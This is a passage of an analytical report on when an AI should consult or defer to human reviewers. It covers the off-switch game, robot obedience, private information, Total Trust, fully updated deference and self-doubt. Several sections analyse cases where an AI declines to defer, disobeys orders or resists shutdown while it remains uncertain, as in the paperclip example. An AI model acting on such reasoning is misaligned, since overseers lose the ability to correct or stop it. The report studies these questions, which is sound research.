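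Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value for the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Deferring is better than acting at once when

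P(bad) × P(she stops it if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops it if good) × average gain

For the careful reviewer, the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 × 100, or 1.8, and the right side is 0.98 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.98. The AI should therefore defer to her if it would otherwise not hear her answer. For the over-cautious reviewer, the right side is 2.45, so the AI should not defer.

### Misleading answers

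A person's answer may fail to reflect what she wants because the AI mishears it, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth shows that even a little of this can remove the AI's incentive to defer.

His hotel-booking assistant thinks the room's value to its user, Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. It is therefore 90% confident that she wants the room, and booking at once has an expected value of 40. If her answer is perfectly reliable, she approves with probability 0.9, and the room is then worth 45 on average, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 45, or 40.5.

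Now suppose the answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she wants the room. Deferring is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Deferring is worth less than 40 when ε is more than about 1.2%, so the assistant then does better to book without asking. At 2%, deferring is worth 39.68.

If the assistant could consult Alice instead, its expected value would be 40, because it would book the room whatever she said. After a "no" at ε = 2%, there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want the room. But booking an unwanted room loses only 5 on average and booking a wanted one gains 45, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8.

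The error rate that the AI can tolerate depends on what is at stake. If misleading answers are equally likely in both directions, deferring is better than acting at once when the error rate is below

expected loss / (expected loss + expected gain)

Here the expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome times its average size, and likewise for the gain. In the hotel case this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 40.5), or 1.2%. For the plan in the running example it gives 2/(2 + 9.8), or about 17%, because a flaw there is rarer but far more damaging. An AI that recognizes how much it could lose will therefore defer even to fairly unreliable people.

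But the AI works out the possible losses from its own credences. Neth grants that a confident AI's choice not to defer looks acceptable when its initial credences are reasonable. However, the off-switch game was meant to protect people from an AI whose designers had failed to specify its objective correctly. If the AI's willingness to defer depends on its initial credences, the designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange, and such an AI might go ahead without asking.

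Neth argues that a single failure to defer could do irreversible harm, and that misleading signals are common enough to make such failures likely. This was a reply to a referee who objected that such failures might be very rare. Designers could not solve the problem by training an AI to believe that people never mislead, because the AI would then be bad at many tasks that require understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

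### Orders from people who make mistakes

An AI that works with the same person for a long time can learn from the pattern of her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly orders a robot to act. She knows what she values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it well. One kind of robot obeys every order, while another treats the orders as evidence about what she values and does whatever seems best by that standard.

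A robot that has an accurate model of the human and uses its evidence as well as possible never does worse on average than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues prove that complete obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot can do better than following the human's orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

In their simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns more about what the human values, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are noisier evidence.

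The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. For example, a delivery robot that considers only time and distance might treat an order to take the long way round a hospital as a mistake, when the human gave it to spare the patients the noise. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient robot.

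Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. Suppose the robot learns preferences by picking the values that make the human's orders most probable. It should then agree with almost any sensible first order, since it has no earlier orders to weigh against it. The robot can obey during a trial period while checking whether it would have agreed with each order if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

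Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should have them err on the side of obedience. This is sensible if a value missing from the AI's model is more likely, or more dangerous, than a mistaken order. An AI can't easily judge that from its own model alone, since the model doesn't include the missing value.

### When each side has private information

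In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an AI may then do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI's code for the job is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the AI knows which it has. The table shows how much running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

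| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks "Shall I run it?" and can say nothing more. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected value over all four cases is 1.

Suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four possible results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so an AI that always deferred would be worse for both of them.

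A yes-or-no question doesn't let the human use what the AI knows. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly in all four cases, and the expected value would rise to 2. The AI could then always defer. If she told the AI her version instead, it would do equally well without ever deferring. Garber and colleagues prove that in all such games, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss.

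Between these extremes, improving the human's information can make the AI defer less. A second example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always asking, with an expected value of 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best by running code A at once and asking only about code B, which raises the expected value to 4/3. She can then infer from a question that the code is B, so she can safely agree on version 1.1. If the AI still asked every time, she couldn't infer this, and the expected value would be only 7/6.

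Garber and colleagues also find cases where an AI defers less after losing some of its information, or after gaining a limited ability to send messages. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it and the human are using what they know. But these models assume that the AI shares the human's goals. People who doubt that have another reason to want an AI to defer, which the models' pay-offs do not include.

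### Trusting someone with any decision

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define what it means to defer to someone's opinions in general, rather than on a single choice. An agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would prefer to base the choice on her opinions than on its own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney.

Deferring to a reviewer in Dorst and colleagues' sense requires much more than deferring to her on one plan. With the original pay-offs, letting a reviewer with *p* = 50% decide is worth 0.61 more than ignoring her. If the plan would gain 50 instead of 10, going ahead is worth 47, and her false alarms lose more than her insight saves, so letting her decide is worth 1.35 less than ignoring her. The AI can reasonably let her settle the first decision but not the second, so it doesn't defer to her in this sense.

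An older principle, *Reflection*, tells an agent to adopt the expert's credences as soon as it learns what they are. Let π be the agent's own credences, *P* the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ one particular set of credences. Then

π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ

For example, if an AI learns that the expert gives a flaw a 30% chance, its own credence in a flaw should become 30%.

Reflection fails when the expert is *modest*, meaning that she is not certain her opinions are the expert ones. Suppose an AI wants to defer to whichever member of a team has the best judgment. That person is Ana, but she is only 70% sure of it. When the AI learns that Ana is the expert, it becomes certain that she is. But Reflection requires it to adopt all of Ana's credences, including her 70% credence that she is the expert, and it cannot be both certain and 70% sure. Reflection therefore rules out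 deferring to anyone with reasonable doubts about their own expertise.

A popular repair, *New Reflection*, tells the agent to adopt the credences the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert:

π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ(· | *P* = ρ)

Ana would then be certain too, so the contradiction disappears. But the repaired principle, New Reflection, is too weak. Suppose an expert's credence in a flaw is 20% whenever there is a flaw and 80% whenever there is none. If she learned that her own credence was 20%, she could work out that there was a flaw, and so could the AI, so they would agree, as New Reflection requires. But she hasn't learned this, and anyone who let her bet for them using her actual credences would lose every time.

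Dorst and colleagues propose a principle of intermediate strength, *Total Trust*. For any uncertain quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

E_π(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here E(*X*) is the expert's estimate of *X*, and E_π is the agent's own estimate. The principle means that if the agent learns that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, its own estimate should also be at least *t*. It also implies that if the agent learns that the expert's estimate is at most *t*, its own should be at most *t*.

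Total Trust allows for modest experts because the agent's estimate may be more extreme than the expert's. Suppose an AI is unsure whether there is a flaw, and the expert's credence in a flaw is 90% if there is one and 20% if there is none. When the AI learns that her credence is at least 90%, it becomes certain that there is a flaw, which satisfies the principle.

Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent has Total Trust in an expert exactly when it would let her make every decision on its behalf. To see why Total Trust is necessary, suppose the AI would estimate *X* at only 8 if it learned that the expert's estimate was at least 10, and the choice is between *X* and a guaranteed amount just under 10. If that amount is close enough to 10, the expert takes *X* exactly when her estimate is at least 10. The AI expects *X* to be worth only 8 in those cases, so it would rather take the guaranteed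 amount itself than let her choose.

They also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure. An agent therefore has the same reasons to let an expert decide as to believe her estimates.

The reviewer with *p* = 50% fails this test because she is overconfident. She treats a flaw as certain whenever she reports one, while the AI puts the chance at only 18.3% after her warning. Suppose she had the same insight but put the chance of a flaw at 18.3% whenever she would have objected, and at 0.96% otherwise. The AI would agree with both figures, so it could let her decide about the plan whatever its pay-offs.

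### Deferring on one question

People rarely defer to anyone about everything. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, someone might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They define *local* deference by applying the same conditions only to quantities determined by the answer to one question. An AI could have Total Trust in a reviewer about which roads are open but not about its budget.

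Local deference does not require the AI to adopt the expert's credences, even if she is certain of her own expertise. A case adapted from Dorst and colleagues has four equally likely kinds of plan:

| Kind of plan | Expert's credence in a flaw |
|---|---|
| Obviously flawed | 100% |
| Subtly flawed | 60% |
| Sound but suspicious | 60% |
| Obviously sound | 0% |

If the AI learns that her credence is exactly 60%, its own should be 50% rather than her figure, because half of the plans she gives 60% are flawed. But if it learns only that her credence is at least 60%, its own should be two thirds, and if it learns only that hers is at most 60%, one third. It has Total Trust in her on this question, and would rather let her decide any bet about flaws than decide it without her.

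The AI would do better still to consult her. Suppose a bet costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the plan is flawed. On its own, the AI declines and gets 0. If it defers, she bets on every plan except the obviously sound ones, for an average gain of 0.0875. If it consults her, it can correct her 60% estimate that a plan is flawed to 50% and bet only when she is certain, for an average gain of 0.1125. Dorst and colleagues' account therefore explains when deferring to someone is better than deciding without her, but deferring can still be worse than hearing her opinion and then choosing.

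### When the AI has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could do this by observing people's behaviour. Once the AI has learned all it can from them about what they want, it no longer has an informational reason to defer, a problem known as *fully updated deference*.

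Scott Alexander gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes people don't want blue paperclips but still can't tell which of the other two they want.

Suppose a world full of the right product is worth 1 to the AI and a world full of the wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the AI off, they will create a world worth 0.7 by its standards.

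| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the two products | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Let people switch it off | 0.7 |
| Stay on, find out which product people want, then make it | 1, minus the cost of finding out |

With only the first three options, the AI would let people switch it off. The fourth is better as long as finding out lowers the payoff by less than 0.3. So the AI has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain, because it expects to become certain later. Meanwhile, people may want neither product.

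In the off-switch game, an AI that is already certain about the value of its action gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfectly rational human. If there is any chance that the human will err, the AI does better not to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add that if communicating lowers its payoff at all, an AI that is certain never defers, however rational the human is. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which an AI learned a human's tastes from 30 imperfect comparisons. An AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while AIs that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

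Designers might try to preserve the AI's uncertainty, but *updated deference* explains why several ways of doing so fail:

- The AI might believe that it can't learn its true goal by watching people. But then their actions, including reaching for the off switch, tell it nothing about that goal, and it has no reason to defer to them.
- The AI might believe that what people do is fairly good by the standards of every goal it still considers possible, and so doesn't reveal which is right. But then a more capable AI could probably find something even better by all those standards.
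- The AI might have doubts that no evidence could resolve. It would then average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a single fixed goal.

Alexander also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game. Russell argued that an AI that learns human preferences is real progress, even if someone still has to specify how it learns. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct method is much easier than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences could be far simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule is wrong, the AI will learn the wrong goal and resist correction just as firmly as if someone had programmed that goal directly.

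Russell also maintained that the AI would let itself be shut off, for the reasons in the original paper. He stressed that it starts with weak assumptions about human preferences and becomes more certain only gradually. If so, its reason to defer weakens just as slowly, and people have time to correct it. This is a good reply for the early stages of learning, provided the AI does not look ahead and resist shutdown to protect what it will learn later.

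The eventual loss of deference is harmful if the AI's initial hypotheses leave out what people actually want. The AI then resembles Milli and colleagues' robot with missing features, which disobeys orders it should have followed. If the hypotheses do include what people want, the AI resembles the robot with an accurate model, which ends up disobeying only mistaken orders. According to *updated deference*, no known formal proposal for specifying the right hypotheses had survived criticism as of 2017.

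Another reply is that an AI may never learn everything people could tell it. Even if it knew exactly what they valued, they would still notice new things it had missed, such as a road closed that morning. This would keep *p* above zero for new plans, so the AI would continue to have a reason to consult people, but it would not by itself be a reason to let them overrule the conclusion the AI reached after hearing what they had seen.

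According to *updated deference*, that would require the AI to believe that its conclusion would be worse than people's even after it had considered all the evidence, including their attempt to shut it down. Such a belief is hard to build into an ordinary decision-maker. When such an agent receives evidence that its reasoning is flawed, it revises its beliefs and then treats the revised beliefs as the best guide to action.

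## When the AI doubts its own calculation

An AI that estimates what a reviewer's answer is worth uses the same reasoning that produced its plan. If that reasoning is faulty, the estimate may be faulty too, and asking may look less worthwhile than it is. This can happen in three ways:

- The blind spot that hides a flaw also lowers *q*, the AI's credence in a flaw.
- The AI cannot include in its calculation an answer it has never thought of.
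- The AI may fail to recognize a correct objection when a reviewer shows it one, so it has to take on trust advice that it expected to check.

### When one mistake hides both the flaw and the need to ask

Suppose an AI plans a delivery route over a bridge after misreading the bridge's weight limit. Because of that error, the AI finds nothing wrong with the route and considers a flaw unlikely. It therefore sees little need to consult a human reviewer, who could correct the error.

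An ideal reasoner's 2% credence in a flaw would already allow for its own mistakes. A real system may arrive at 2% by searching the plan for flaws, without allowing for the chance that the search was poor. Suppose the AI now gives a 10% chance to its estimate being unreliable, and flaws occur 20% of the time in such cases. Its credence in a flaw becomes

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8%

The plan is then worth 0.962 × 10 − 0.038 × 100 = 5.82, instead of 7.8. If the AI has to take a reviewer's answer on trust and her false-alarm rate is 0.1, the break-even odds fall from 0.39 to 0.1 × 5.82 / 3.8 = 0.153, and the break-even credence falls from 28% to about 13%. An answer from a reviewer with *p* = 20%, which had no value before, is now worth 0.29. If the AI can check a reviewer's answer for free, the answer's value rises from 2*p* to 3.8*p*.

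An AI's doubt about its own estimate lowers the threshold but does not remove it. An AI with 10% doubt still gains nothing from a reviewer with *p* = 10% if it doesn't check what the reviewer says.

| Chance that the estimate is unreliable | Credence in a flaw, *q* | Expected utility of the plan | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.80 | 28% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 5.82 | 13% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 3.84 | 6.4% |
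| 39% | 9.0% | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 11.0% | −2.10 | 18% |

In the last row the threshold rises again, because an AI with that much doubt holds off by default.

Doubt changes the result only if it changes the average probability. An AI that thinks the true chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1% or 3% should still use 2%. Similarly, if it thinks the chance that its estimate is unreliable is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, it can use 10%. Adding more layers of doubt therefore does not keep lowering the threshold.

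The value of a reviewer's answer also depends on which plans she has insight into. Suppose she has insight into 10% of plans overall, but into 55% of those the AI judges unreliably and only 5% of the rest. Her unchecked answer is then worth 0.58 instead of nothing, because she tends to see the flaws the AI misses.

The AI can estimate how often it misses flaws without knowing what it is missing. It can look up past plans that it gave a 2% chance of being flawed. If 3.8% of them turned out to be flawed, its estimates are too low for plans of that kind.

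Such records are probably a better guide than asking a model how sure it is. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Orgad and colleagues. A classifier that used a model's internal states to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The experiment tested one model on one set of questions, but it suggests that a system can contain information about its errors that it does not report.

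### Answers the AI has not thought of

The formula for the value of information sums over the possible answers, so it leaves out any answer the AI cannot imagine. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) separates the benefit of learning which possibility is real from the benefit of realizing that a possibility exists.

His simplest example has two equally likely states of the world. A producer can earn up to 2 in either state. A producer aware of only one state prepares for it alone, earns nothing in the other, and averages 1. A producer who knows the true state in advance always earns 2. Awareness and information are therefore worth 1 together, but how much of that comes from each depends on the producer's options.

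Suppose a farmer has never considered the possibility of a dry year. If each field sown for dry weather leaves one fewer for wet-weather crops, the farmer still averages 1 after hearing about droughts, so awareness is worth nothing and a perfect forecast is worth 1. If one crop earns nearly 2 in both kinds of year, the farmer can switch to it after hearing about droughts, so awareness is worth nearly 1 and the forecast adds almost nothing. Quiggin proves that the combined value of awareness and information stays fixed in a much wider class of problems, so the more awareness is worth, the less information is worth.

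An AI that has never considered that its plan could be flawed always goes ahead. Someone who knows that the chance of a flaw is 2% can calculate what the AI is missing:

| Loss if flawed, *L* | Value of learning that a flaw is possible | Further value of learning whether there is one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 20 |

When the loss is 100, the AI would go ahead even if it knew the risk, but when the loss is 1,000, mentioning the risk is enough to make it hold off. In that second case, mentioning the risk is worth more than then telling the AI whether the flaw exists. An AI unaware of the risk would calculate all these values as zero.

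A safe default therefore gives less protection than it seemed to. An AI that knows about a possible loss of 500 million holds off, so no answer about the plan's soundness can gain it more than 9.8. But if the AI has never thought of that loss, it goes ahead, with an expected loss of about 10 million. Only someone who already knows about the danger can calculate the 10 million, so the AI cannot use it to justify asking.

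The AI can keep a record of surprises. If reviewers of its last 1,000 plans pointed out four real flaws of kinds it had never considered, and each would have lost 100, then unforeseen answers were worth an average of 0.4 per plan. The AI can add this to its estimate of *V* without knowing what the next surprise will be.

New awareness can also mislead. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent that is unaware of some possibilities, even if its credences about everything else are correct, because the agent misunderstands what changes in its own awareness reveal. For instance, an AI may learn from a reviewer who mentions an unfamiliar risk but learn nothing when she doesn't mention it, because it cannot wonder why she left out a risk it has never conceived of.

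### Objections the AI cannot recognize

Suppose a reviewer with *p* = 50% points to a flaw, and the AI checks and sees nothing wrong. It could dismiss her warning if its checks were perfect, but suppose its blind spot makes it miss half of the real flaws she shows it.

In 10,000 plans, she gives 600 warnings, of which 110 concern flawed plans. The AI's check confirms 50 of these flaws. Of the other 550 warnings, 60 (10.9%) still concern flawed plans. The AI should hold off when the chance of a flaw is above 9.1%, so it should heed these warnings even though it cannot see what she means. If it went ahead whenever its check didn't confirm a flaw, her advice would be worth 0.50 to it instead of 0.61, or nothing if the check confirmed none of the real flaws.

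The AI can measure how good its checks are by running them on past flaws that it missed and people then explained to it. Testing the checks on flaws it found by itself would make them look better than they are. Panigrahy and Sharan proved that an accurate, trusted system must miss some things people can easily prove. Their result is about finding answers, and does not imply that the system would reject a proof once it saw one.

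### When self-doubt is a reason not to ask

An AI that doubts its judgment may also doubt that it will respond well to what humans tell it. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize, and Neth shows what can happen when the agent isn't certain.

In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If she sees the first toss and conditionalizes, she will think the second toss is 2/3 likely to match it and make a small bet with an expected value of 1/3. But she might give the first toss too much weight and make a much riskier bet, which has an expected value of −2 by her present credences. If she thinks the chance of this is more than 1/7, she should refuse to see the first toss, even though it is free and relevant. Her doubt alone makes refusal rational, even if she would in fact always conditionalize.

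AI systems have good reason for the same doubt. Neth points out that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it, and that any physical machine can malfunction. He proves that if an agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best and its possible pay-offs are varied enough, any positive chance of failing to conditionalize makes free information harmful in at least one decision. If the chance of error is small, though, it may matter only in unusual decisions.

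The careful reviewer's advice raises the AI's expected utility from 7.8 to 8.62. Suppose that, with probability ε, hearing any answer makes the AI so unsure of itself that it holds off regardless of what she says. The expected gain from asking is then 8.62(1 − ε) − 7.8, which is positive only if ε is below about 9.5%.

Doubt about the plan, by contrast, makes asking more valuable. If the AI's credence in a flaw is 3.8%, the careful reviewer's answer is worth 2.46, three times as much as before. The AI should then ask her unless ε is above about 30%. So self-doubt is a reason to ask if the AI is more likely to have misjudged the plan than to mishandle the answer.

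An AI in this position may also do better to defer than to consult. An ideal reasoner never would if the query cost were the same. With ε at 5%, consulting the careful reviewer is worth 0.39, while arranging in advance for her answer to be final is worth the full 0.82. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would cloud his judgment.

### Doubting a conclusion without giving it up

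Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning *higher-order evidence*. A reviewer's warning that an AI's plans of a certain kind often fail is an example, because it concerns how well the AI plans and does not identify anything wrong with the present plan.

Dorst explains in *Evidence* why some self-doubt is necessary for taking disagreement seriously. Two colleagues look at the same two spoons and disagree about which is longer. If one were certain they had judged the evidence correctly, they would attribute the disagreement to the other's mistake and ignore it. The same is true of an AI and a reviewer who have the same facts. Unless the AI allows that it may have drawn the wrong conclusion from them, the reviewer's disagreement gives it no reason to reconsider.

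Dorst also proves that an agent with this kind of self-doubt can still always prefer to use free evidence. The agent can be unsure what its evidence supports, as long as it defers to that evidence roughly as Total Trust requires someone to defer to an expert. Ann's problem is different because she is unsure what she will do with the evidence once she has it.

Agolli argues that an AI should not automatically abandon every conclusion it judges to be poorly supported. He considers 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has warned an AI about, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion scores 1, keeping a badly reasoned one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. Dropping all 1,000 therefore scores 0, while keeping them all scores −800.

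Now suppose the AI decides whether to keep a conclusion using an internal signal that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. It keeps 95 good conclusions and 45 bad ones, for a score of 50. The part of the AI that assesses its reasoning cannot use this signal. Its assessments are right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it rejects 101 of the conclusions that the AI keeps, and 57 of those are well-founded. Dropping these 101 conclusions would lower the score to 37. Assessments that are right 92% of the time can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where they would overrule the AI.

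The criticism is still useful, because 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are ill-founded, compared with one of the 39 that the AI keeps and approves in its self-assessment. If unchecked reports are scored in the same way and each check subtracts 0.2 from the score, the disputed conclusions are worth checking but the approved ones are not. Agolli therefore recommends that criticism lead to investigation, and says it can justify delaying an irreversible act even when the AI has good grounds for keeping its belief.

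Agolli grants that nobody has shown that any current system works this way, and his example depends on treating the two kinds of mistake as equally serious. In this report's running example, a flawed plan loses ten times what a sound plan gains. If keeping a sound conclusion scored 1 and keeping an ill-founded one scored −10, following the signal would score 95 − 450, or −355. Dropping the disputed conclusions as well would leave 38 sound ones and one ill-founded one, for a score of 28. With these weights, the argument against automatic withdrawal fails in Agolli's own example. His case for checking does not depend on equal weights, and consulting a reviewer is one way to check.

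### The cost of deciding whether to ask

Even an AI that trusts its calculations has to decide when to make them. I. J. Good treated thinking as one way of gathering information, which, like the others, has a value and takes effort. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, describes this as posing questions to oneself. An AI could therefore check whether it is worthwhile to calculate the value of a reviewer's answer before doing so. But this check also takes effort, so perhaps the AI should first calculate whether to make it, and so on without end.

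In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald describe an Othello program that, as a shortcut, valued each step of its search as if that step would be the last. They show that this assumption does not hold in general. Judging reviewers one at a time has the same weakness when two warnings are needed to change the AI's mind. Even so, the Othello program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

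A perfect solution may be out of reach. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding which computations to make is often harder than the original problem.

Icard suggests ending the regress with a very simple monitor that only chooses whether to think or act. It runs whenever the agent faces a decision, and again after each round of thinking. It might use only a rough estimate of the stakes and how much time has passed. The agent can still reason about its reasoning, but it doesn't need to deliberate about whether to deliberate, because the monitor works like a reflex.

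### Calculating each time or following a rule

A designer could use a similar shortcut for consulting people, such as a standing rule to ask before any act that the AI cannot undo. Russell and Subramanian support this general approach, arguing that designers should look for the best program a machine can run because they control programs, not individual acts. They compare this to the move in moral philosophy from judging single acts to judging policies.

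Suppose an AI makes 1,000 plans, and consulting the careful reviewer has a query cost of 0.4. Her answer is worth 0.82 for 100 of the plans and cannot change the AI's choice for the other 900.

- An AI that calculates correctly each time asks about the right 100 plans and gains 42, minus the cost of 1,000 calculations.
- An AI that follows the rule asks about 90 of those plans and, unnecessarily, about 18 of the others. It gains 37.8 and loses 7.2, for a total of 30.6.

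The rule is better if each calculation subtracts more than about 0.011 from the payoff. It does not depend on *q*, so an AI that wrongly considers its plan safe will still ask. But after it hears the answer, a mistaken *q* can lead it to ignore a warning it should heed.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, proposes something broader than a rule for particular acts. He argues that designers should make superintelligent AI humble, cautious and multilateral:

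- **Humble.** The AI recognizes a significant chance that those who disagree with it are right. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any student but accepts that a student could be right about a passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an expert who disagrees, and an AI could imagine another superintelligence doing so.
- **Cautious.** The AI often refrains from doing what it thinks best if that would be disruptive. It takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and then reassesses.
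- **Multilateral.** The AI seeks the support of others before acting, including people and AI systems with different designs or goals. It presents arguments evenhandedly and does not manipulate anyone into agreeing.

Humility in this sense is a more demanding form of the nonzero credence that first raised the question of whether to ask. Humility alone would let the AI compare *V* with *c* and go ahead without consulting anyone, but caution and multilaterality make it ask.

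Schwitzgebel's main argument is that ordinary decision theory makes everyone "a decider for the world". If an act needs only one agent, someone who thinks it beneficial can carry it out even if 99% of the others disagree. Suppose each of 100 AI systems has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one. The chance that at least one acts is about 63%. If each first needed the approval of one other system, equally likely to be mistaken, that chance would fall to about 1%. The real improvement would be smaller because systems that share training data will tend to make the same mistakes. This is a reason to include people and differently built systems.

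Schwitzgebel finds precedents in Edmund Burke, who preferred gradual change because sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee, and in ancient Daoism, which he reads as advising people not to impose their sense of what is best. He imagines a Daoist superintelligence that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals. In a comment, Jared Harris objected that such an AI might preserve what it found beautiful against people's wishes, or manipulate them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Restraint is therefore no substitute for consulting people, since an AI can leave them alone without learning what they want.

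A more general objection to standing rules is that they waste good opportunities. Suppose one opportunity in ten disappears while the AI waits for the careful reviewer. If the AI thinks there is a 2% chance of a flaw, always asking is worth 0.9 × 8.62, or 7.76, slightly less than the 7.8 it expects from going ahead. The AI can then reasonably see the rule as causing a small but repeated loss.

Designers may reply that they don't trust the AI's 2% estimate. If past plans suggest the figure is 3.8%, going ahead is worth only 5.82, while always asking is worth 7.45 even with the lost opportunities. The rule that looked slightly wasteful is then clearly worth having. But designers need evidence for their distrust, because distrusting every estimate an AI makes, whatever its record, could justify any amount of delay.

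### Whose credences count

What an AI is required to do can therefore depend on whose credences go into the calculation. It helps to separate three uses of decision theory, as Icard does: agents use it to *deliberate*, others use it to *assess* what agents did, and designers use it to *design* agents. He compares a limited agent to a person in a maze. It makes little sense to criticize that person for not finding the best route on the first attempt.

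An AI has only its own credences to use when it deliberates. If these imply that a human's answer cannot change its choice, it can consistently decline to ask. An assessor may still criticize it for ignoring records it could have used. Designers face a different question, which is what system to build, and they should answer it using their own best estimates of how that system will behave.

Good's theorem does not settle the designers' question because, as Neth notes, the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing. To see how far the AI's and the designers' views can differ, consider the over-cautious reviewer, who often raises false alarms, and suppose the AI's credence in a flaw is 2% and the designers' is 6%.

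| Policy | Value by the AI's credence | Value by the designers' credence |
|---|---|---|
| Consult her | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to her | −0.65 | 3.05 |

Consulting has no value even by the designers' credence, because the AI would go ahead despite the human's warnings. The designers would therefore want the AI to defer to the human, even though the AI would expect deferring to lead to a worse outcome.

The disagreement may disappear if the AI learns why the designers chose their rule. If they relied on records of many similar plans, and this leads the AI to raise its own credence to 6%, it will heed her warnings without having to defer. If the AI has good reason to think the records do not apply to its current plan, it may rationally keep its 2%, and the conflict remains.

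The designers could also be wrong. If one of the two figures must be right, deferring is the better policy when the designers' figure has more than about an 18% chance of being the right one. The designers have to judge that chance before they build the AI, and the AI will make its own estimate once it is running.
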